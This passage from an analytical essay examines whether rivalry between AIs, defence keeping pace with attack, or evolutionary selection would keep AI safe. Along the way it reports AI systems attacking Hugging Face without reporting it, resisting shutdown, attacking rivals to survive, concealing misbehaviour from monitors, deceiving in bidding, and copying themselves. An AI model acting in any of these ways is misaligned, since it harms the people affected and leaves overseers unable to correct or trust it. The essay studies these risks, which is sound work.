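The second argument holds that people will have powerful AI on their side when one system goes wrong, so it does not require companies to be careful. David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, bases it on what he calls reciprocal accountability. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he argued that free societies control powerful people by letting rivals watch and expose one another, as companies, politicians and lawyers do. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), he applied this to machines, arguing that someone facing a hostile superintelligence will need another superintelligence, just as someone facing an aggressive lawyer hires another lawyer. For this to work, each AI must be a distinct individual with a reputation to lose, so Brin wants AIs to have verifiable identities and wants people to refuse to deal with any that lack them. He also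 suggests that AIs could earn rewards for reporting the misconduct of others.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that no single AI is likely to get far enough ahead to need such policing. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he predicted that AI would improve as most technologies do, through many small advances that spread among many firms. In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), he wrote that for one AI to take over, it would have to find a way to improve itself enormously across a wide range of tasks, while its owners failed to notice and nobody else could keep up. He thinks this combination is very unlikely.

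Hanson also gives a reason why strong AIs might leave weaker humans alone. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he argued that it matters more for robots to be law-abiding than to share human values. Robots that relied on property law to keep the peace among themselves would hesitate to rob humans, because doing so could undermine that law. This is a deterrent if everyone lives under one legal system. But European settlers in the Americas upheld property rights among themselves while seizing land from the existing inhabitants. They needed a clear line between people the law protected and people it did not, and AIs could easily draw one between themselves and humans.

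Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questions whether advanced AI has to consist of rival agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes a large collection of separate services, each doing a limited task such as translating, designing a circuit or writing a program. Some services would develop better services, so AI research could speed up without any one system improving itself. To get a safe plan for a bridge, a person might have several systems propose designs and several others look for flaws. Drexler thinks people could prevent these systems from conspiring by building them differently, training them on different data, giving them opposing tasks and not letting them remember earlier dealings with one another.

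This prediction has proved only partly right. Companies do use many copies of a model with narrow assignments, but they also sell general agents that work for hours towards a goal, because customers find them useful. Developers could still choose the proposed design, but they would have to give up some of what makes general agents profitable, and the first half of the argument gives little reason to expect them to do so for the sake of outsiders.

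### Equal strength and independence

AIs can balance each other only if none is much stronger than the rest combined. In August 2025, Sacks cited the rivalry between several companies with strong models as protection against an "Orwellian" future in which one model or faction rules (Fortune, 2025). He also counted on open-source models, which he said offered 80 to 90 per cent of the capability at a fraction of the cost. By September 2026 he was calling the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two companies are enough for price competition, but they leave little margin if one goes wrong or both share the same flaw.

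How long a lead must be to matter also depends on the speed of progress. If better methods raise efficiency sixfold each year, a company three months ahead has methods about 1.6 times as efficient as its rival's. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, the same three-month lead would make them about 88 times as efficient. Hanson expects advances to leak too quickly for such a gap to last. But leading companies use their best models in-house before anyone else can study them, and rivals cannot check a system they do not know about.

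The other AIs must also be willing to report or resist the one that misbehaves. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and none alerted the company. If each had decided independently and had a 1 per cent chance of reporting, the probability that all 700 would stay silent would have been about one in a thousand. Copies of one model do not decide independently, so many copies may be little more likely to report than one. This is weak evidence against Drexler, who wanted systems that differ from one another, but it is good evidence against assuming that large numbers are enough. Models from rival companies are probably more independent, though they learn from much of the same text, and their developers have similar reasons to reward the same kinds of cheating.

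Even a stable balance of power among AIs might not protect humans. In the late 18th century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept one another in check partly by dividing all of Poland among themselves. Rival AIs protect people only if enough of them are loyal to people, and making them loyal is the alignment problem that the balance was supposed to make less urgent.

### Whether defence keeps up with attack

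Equal and independent AIs would still offer limited protection if attacking were much easier than defending. Andreessen thinks governments and companies can use AI to strengthen their defences. Cybersecurity is the best place to test this, because AI already finds software flaws faster than people do.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, though a wave of successful AI hackers might have pushed it up. At a steady share, the number of exploited flaws has still roughly doubled, from about 700 to 1,400, and attackers may exploit some of the newest flaws later.

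Repairs lag well behind the discovery of flaws. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Few other software maintainers have Microsoft's resources. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its models have found, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 per cent were therefore fixed, though that share should rise as maintainers work through the reports.

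Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), explain why better tools on both sides might help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose attackers and defenders each have the same chance s of finding a given flaw, independently of each other, and defenders fix a share f of the flaws they find. Attackers can then use the flaw with probability

s × (1 − f × s).

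| Share of found flaws that defenders fix | s = 10% | s = 50% | s = 90% | s = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9% | 25% | 9% | 1% |
| Half | 10% | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 per cent | 10% | 49% | 87% | 95% |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, the danger rises and then almost disappears, because they eventually find nearly every flaw an attacker could use. If they fix only half, the danger rises and stays high. Defenders can do better than the table shows by searching first, or by using the same model as the attackers to find the same flaws, but either helps only if they make the repairs in time. AI can write many of the repairs too, but somebody has to check that each one does not break anything, and hospitals and power companies have to install it on machines they cannot easily switch off.

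Software is also one of the easier things to defend, since a company can copy a repair to millions of computers at almost no cost. Against an engineered virus, defenders would have to make something physical for each person. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna and other companies designed vaccines within weeks, but Britain did not approve the first fully tested one until December. A friendly AI could shorten the design stage, but that stage was already short. Trials, manufacturing and delivery would take longer to speed up, and the virus would keep spreading in the meantime.

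Competing AIs are most likely to keep one another in check where defenders have a head start. In cybersecurity, a developer can provide one by giving the maintainers of important software access to a new model some months before its public release. This is much milder than halting training, but it is still a precautionary restriction. A competitor can also shorten the head start by releasing an equally capable model in the meantime.

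## Whether evolution favours safe AI

Competition also affects which AI systems people go on copying and which they abandon. This looks much like natural selection, and some critics of restriction find the likeness reassuring. In *Darwin among the Machines* (1863), the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the world, but supposed they would "treat us kindly" because they would depend on people for their existence. Later writers have made at least four claims about evolution and AI that are easy to confuse:

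- AI did not evolve by natural selection, so it has no drive to dominate anyone.
- Developers and customers keep obliging systems and discard the rest, much as breeders did with dogs.
- Cooperation wins in the long run, so advanced AI will treat people well.
- AI is the next stage of evolution, and people should not resist it.

The claim that people should make way for AI is not a claim that AI is safe. The other claims are reasons to think Δp is small, but they are hard to combine, because a critic who stresses that AI never evolved can hardly rely on evolution to make it kind.

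### Whether a machine needs a survival instinct

Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". According to the introduction to his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker attributes human despots to natural selection in one species of primate. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the argument more fully in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that animals have a survival instinct because those without one left fewer descendants, and that intelligence, like horns, helps animals survive. People who build an AI can give it intelligence without the instinct. LeCun and Zador also argue that even evolved intelligence need not produce a wish to rule, since female Asian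 elephants live in close groups with no clear hierarchy.

Intelligence alone does not create a wish to dominate, but a system can resist people without one. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with almost any goal has reason to keep running, gather resources and protect its goal from change. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its task if nobody interferes, and a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off first. If only the task counts, the agent does better by disabling its off switch, which raises its chance of success from 81 to 90 per cent, whether the task is curing a disease or sorting invoices.

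This reasoning assumes that the agent notices the option, can carry it out and gives no weight to an instruction to allow shutdown. Maarten Boudry, a Belgian philosopher, finds it weak and speculative. In *What Does AI Want?*, he argues that animals have lasting drives tied to a sense of self, while the goals people program into computers are narrow and depend on context. A language model does nothing until someone prompts it. That describes a chatbot well, but it describes an agent working on a long task less well. Even a goal as narrow as a passing score led agents to attack Hugging Face.

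Language models are also indirectly linked to evolution because they learn from text that evolved creatures wrote. Boudry thinks they sometimes seem deceptive because they imitate deceptive people when the context calls for it. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation in which two agents were running out of energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, but in only 17 per cent when the prompt presented the situation as a game. The other five models never attacked. The percentages are consistent with only six trials per model, so the exact rates mean little. Still, a model can evidently act as if it had a survival instinct without anyone building one in, though many models do not.

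### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that selection could give AI such traits even if it lacks them now. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out, and expects AI to meet them all:

1. Variation: individuals differ. Companies will adapt agents to different jobs and give them different goals and limits.
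2. Retention: new versions resemble earlier ones. Developers modify existing models, reuse their designs and data, or train new systems to imitate old ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others. Companies will copy agents that are cheap and accurate, but perhaps also agents that only seem useful or are awkward to switch off.

Evolution does not require things to reproduce as animals do. In Hendrycks's example, users abandoned Internet Explorer for better products such as Chrome, and Microsoft then built its next browser on the technology behind Chrome.

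Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options and will sometimes earn more, so other companies have a reason to copy them. Companies also save money by removing human checks, and once AI systems design their successors, people have less control over which traits spread. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will probably have little regard for people, even if some developers build safe ones.

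Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety. His evidence is the move from programs like the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to deep learning, which works better but which nobody fully understands. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that they will end up with selfish systems, since a system can be opaque without being selfish.

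### The Price equation and a worked example

Hendrycks supports the three conditions with an equation that George Price, an American population geneticist, published in 1970. It gives the change in the average level of any trait from one round of copying to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is how much of the trait a system has, w is how many copies people make of it, and a bar marks an average. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if systems with more of the trait get more copies. The last term covers changes during copying, with Δz as the difference in the trait between a system and its copies. For example, if a developer retrains every copy to be more cautious, caution increases even when all systems spread equally fast.

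The equation does not depend on genes, so it applies to AI as well as to animals. It applies equally to kindness and cruelty, so it cannot show that selfish systems will spread unless someone first shows that they are copied more than others.

Suppose 10 per cent of systems are a more autonomous variant, which asks for human approval less often. Companies copy this variant 1.5 times as often as the rest. Let z be 1 for the autonomous variant and 0 for the others. The average number of copies is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.05, and the covariance between z and the number of copies is 0.15 − 1.05 × 0.1 = 0.045. After one round, the variant's share rises by 0.045/1.05, or 4.3 percentage points. The table continues the calculation and adds two other cases.

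| Rounds of copying | Companies copy the autonomous variant 1.5 times as often | Companies copy the obliging systems 1.5 times as often | As in the first case, but developers correct 20% of the autonomous copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 7% | 11% |
| 5 | 46% | 1.4% | 18% |
| 10 | 86% | 0.2% | 27% |
| Long run | 100% | 0% | 40% |

If companies prefer obliging systems by the same margin, the autonomous variant practically disappears. Developers can also counteract a preference for autonomy by retraining. In this example, they would have to correct more than a third of the autonomous copies each round to eliminate the variant.

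*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) finds that selection can be extremely slow when the favoured type is rare at first. With the same copying advantage, a variant that began as one system in a million would need 35 rounds to become the majority. That could take many years if each round is a new frontier model, or a day if each round is a new set of written instructions for an existing model.

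### The comparison with dogs

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also met those conditions, but breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and over many generations dogs became mostly meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI is domesticated by that standard, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. They think Hendrycks establishes that AI undergoes natural selection in a broad sense, which includes breeding, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses what reproduces.

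Hendrycks had anticipated this objection. He argues that companies in a competitive market mostly copy whichever systems keep them in business, so he sees little point in distinguishing their choices from natural selection. He is right that a breeder under pressure may breed something nobody wants. But pressure from customers can also favour obedience, so the disagreement depends on what the market rewards. Boudry and Friederich concede that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since some breeders wanted fighting dogs and an army could breed lethal AI while keeping full control of its reproduction.

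In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry raise a different objection to the comparison. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control, and they worry about both. Farmers bred animals for milk or wool, which did not help the animals escape, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, while selection for intelligence may make AI harder to control.

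Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming any harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while companies give AI agents access to the internet, company accounts and tools for writing software. A more capable agent has more ways to cause trouble, though greater ability alone does not motivate it to do so.

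### Experiments with current models

Until recently the debate relied almost entirely on analogies. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested selection on AI agents directly. They gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly different instructions and had them solve the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. Agents earned money for every answer. They paid a fine for wrong answers in one market, and for each token, or fragment of text, they wrote in another. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose instructions were a reworded version of a successful agent's. Nobody told the agents about the money or how they were doing.

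| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for text | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The figures are averages over ten runs. Where text cost money, the surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Agents that wrote out their working were more accurate but more expensive, so the market selected for wrong answers when it selected for cheaper agents. In the condition without selection, rewording alone may have made the agents more careful, which would be an example of the last term of the Price equation, but the change was not statistically significant.

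The experiment partly supports both sides. The type of agent that survived depended on what the market paid for, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. But within 25 rounds the market also spread a harmful trait that nobody paid for. Boudry expects a drive for dominance to take thousands of generations of blind selection. That may be true if selection has to build the drive from nothing. But a language model has already learned many kinds of behaviour from human text, so selection only has to make one of them more common. Still, the researchers used a single model and very simple rules, and real customers would probably stop paying for a calculator that is wrong 90 per cent of the time.

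Other experiments let agents revise themselves. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying et al., 2026), agents rewrote their own instructions while bidding against one another for contracts. They drifted towards misrepresenting their abilities, even where honest bidding could still succeed. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) trained versions of a small open-weight model to use tools properly, then put them through five rounds of experience that rewarded deviations. The trained versions started out better than the original at hard problems but ended up worse. Good behaviour from training can therefore wear off, at least in a small model whose environment consistently rewards other behaviour.

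The kind of competition also affects how agents behave. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) reports that when simulated agents had to compete to survive, between 9 and 14 per cent of their actions were attacks, even at moderate pressure. When every agent survived and they competed for mates instead, the attacks stopped. The agents were responding only to the situation in their prompts, so inheritance played no part.

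### Selecting for the appearance of obedience

Breeders can select only for what they can observe. Hendrycks tells the story of a dog in Paris in 1908 that was given a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. The dog soon rescued more children, until people realised that it was pushing the children in.

Suppose 90 per cent of AI systems are obliging, 9 per cent openly pursue some other goal, and 1 per cent do so only when they are unlikely to be caught. Companies copy both kinds of misbehaving system 1.5 times as often as obliging ones, unless testers catch them. In each round, the testers catch 90 per cent of the open kind but only 20 per cent of the hidden kind. After two rounds, misbehaving systems have fallen from 10 per cent of the total to about 2 per cent, so the testing appears to work. But the hidden kind grows by a fifth each round relative to the obliging systems. It makes up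 30 per cent of the total after 20 rounds and more than 70 per cent after 30.

Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide its motives only if it already had selfish ones, so the argument is circular. They also think deception would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. But concealment can arise without an earlier selfish motive. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but stopped revealing it. In Lo and Zhao's own model, penalties produce real obedience only if they are large enough to deter misbehaviour but not so large that evasion becomes the better strategy.

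Boudry also cites evidence that successive models have done better on alignment tests, and describes this as domestication working as intended. That may be right, but scores would also improve at first if developers were selecting for concealment, a possibility that Claude Opus 5.5 raised in the UK AISI follow-up. Inspecting a model's internal workings would help to show which is happening. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) predicts that people will keep judging complex AI by its outward behaviour, which could miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry agrees that this is a risk, but points out that dog breeders knew nothing about genes either. Breeders had more room for mistakes, however, because one bad dog can do only limited harm.

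### Systems that copy themselves

Both sides agree that AI could become dangerous if people lost control of its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich say that AI would then have "gone feral", like a domestic animal that breeds in the wild, and that competition among capable feral systems could seriously endanger human societies. Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect attempt to stop such systems would select for the ones best at escaping, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The systems would not have to be very intelligent, since even the rabies virus, which has no brain, manipulates the mammals it infects.

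They disagree about how close this is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers and installed copies there. They accept that this is not yet evolution, but think it could allow evolution to begin. Boudry expects any outbreak to resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won outright. He argues that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, and that obedient AIs could track down the feral ones. The last point depends on reliably loyal AIs, a difficulty that also faces the idea that rival AIs will keep one another in check.

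Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle and want governments to act at once. Boudry, one of the main critics of the evolutionary case for alarm, objects to the principle for much the same reason as Sunstein. But he supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, which is a precautionary restriction.

Regulators would still have to decide which systems the ban covered. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for a measurable test of whether a model and the software around it can replicate, pass on changes and undergo selection. A ban on release would also not prevent an accidental escape.

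### Whether cooperation would include people

Evolution produces cooperation as well as conflict, and some writers expect advanced AI to be moral for that reason. The usual evidence comes from Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who ran two computer tournaments around 1980 in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma against each other many times. Tit for Tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move, won both. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, drew on this kind of research in *Beyond AI* (2007) and hoped that machines cleverer than people would also be more ethical.

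Axelrod's result depends on both players having something to offer. Suppose helping a partner costs c, the partner's help is worth b, and the chance of meeting again is d. Refusing to help saves c now, but a partner who plays Tit for Tat will withhold help worth b next time. Helping therefore pays only if

d × b > c.

If an AI gains 10 from people's help and loses 2 by helping them, cooperation benefits it as long as the chance of another meeting exceeds 20 per cent. But if the AI learns to do nearly everything for itself and gains only 1 from people's help, cooperation leaves it worse off however often they meet. Hendrycks makes the same point by observing that people seldom cooperate with ravens. Advanced AIs might cooperate very well with one another and leave people out.

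Cooperation does not always emerge among equals either. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could donate to one another, and each new generation took advice from the more successful half of the last. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those built on GPT-4o and did not reliably increase among those built on Gemini 1.5.

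Lo and Zhao give a better reason for hope. Copies of an AI share the same weights and infrastructure, so one fault can disable many at once, and people decide which to restore. In an invented example, a selfish line of AIs doubles in every normal round, while a helpful line grows 1.8-fold because it uses some of its resources to help people. Every fifth round a fault strikes, and people restore half of the helpful copies but only a tenth of the selfish ones. Over five rounds the selfish line grows 1.6-fold and the helpful line 5.2-fold. Selection favours helping people, even though it slows growth in normal rounds.

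The advantage disappears if AIs no longer need people to restore them. If both lines can restore half of their own copies, the selfish line grows 8-fold and overtakes the helpful one. The advantage also disappears if people cannot tell which systems helped them, or do not bother to find out. Checking takes effort but benefits everyone, including those who don't check, so Lo and Zhao expect people to do too little of it. Even when selection favours some helpfulness, it may not favour enough for humanity to survive. Their model updates Butler's idea that dependence makes machines kind, and suggests people should set up the right rewards while AI still depends on them.

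Hall's hope could also come true if sufficiently intelligent systems discover what is right and act on it. Hendrycks replies that this would happen only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and an AI that knows them will obey them. An AI that tried to maximise total happiness, for example, might replace people with digital minds that need less space and energy.

### Whether people should welcome a successor

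Some people would not object to that replacement. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, who would take over from their parents. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said in 2023 that people should prepare for succession by AI rather than resist it. Hendrycks also quotes Jürgen Schmidhuber, another prominent AI researcher, as saying that humans will not remain "the crown of creation" and that this is fine.

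Even if AI is likely to replace people, it does not follow that anyone should help it or stand aside. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the 18th century that what is the case does not by itself establish what ought to be. The argument needs a further premise, that whatever evolution produces is good. But evolution also produced smallpox, and hardly anyone thinks doctors were wrong to eradicate it. Hendrycks adds that evolution often traps species in arms races that leave them no better off, so unrestrained competition might be bad for the AIs too.

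Supporters of succession can argue, without appealing to evolution, that digital minds could live longer and happier lives than people do. That is a serious ethical position, but it gives them a reason to care which AIs take over, because selection spreads whatever gets copied, whether or not it is conscious or happy. Hendrycks argues that even someone with cosmic ambitions for AI should accept a delay, since each year of waiting would lose at most a few galaxies, while a careless start could ruin the entire future.

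In the inequality, approving of AI replacing humanity lowers L, the loss if the catastrophe happens, and leaves Δp unchanged. Someone who thinks this replacement would be no loss has no reason to give up anything to prevent it, however likely it is. Better evidence about AI would not settle the disagreement over whether it would be a loss, and most of the people who would be replaced have not agreed to this.
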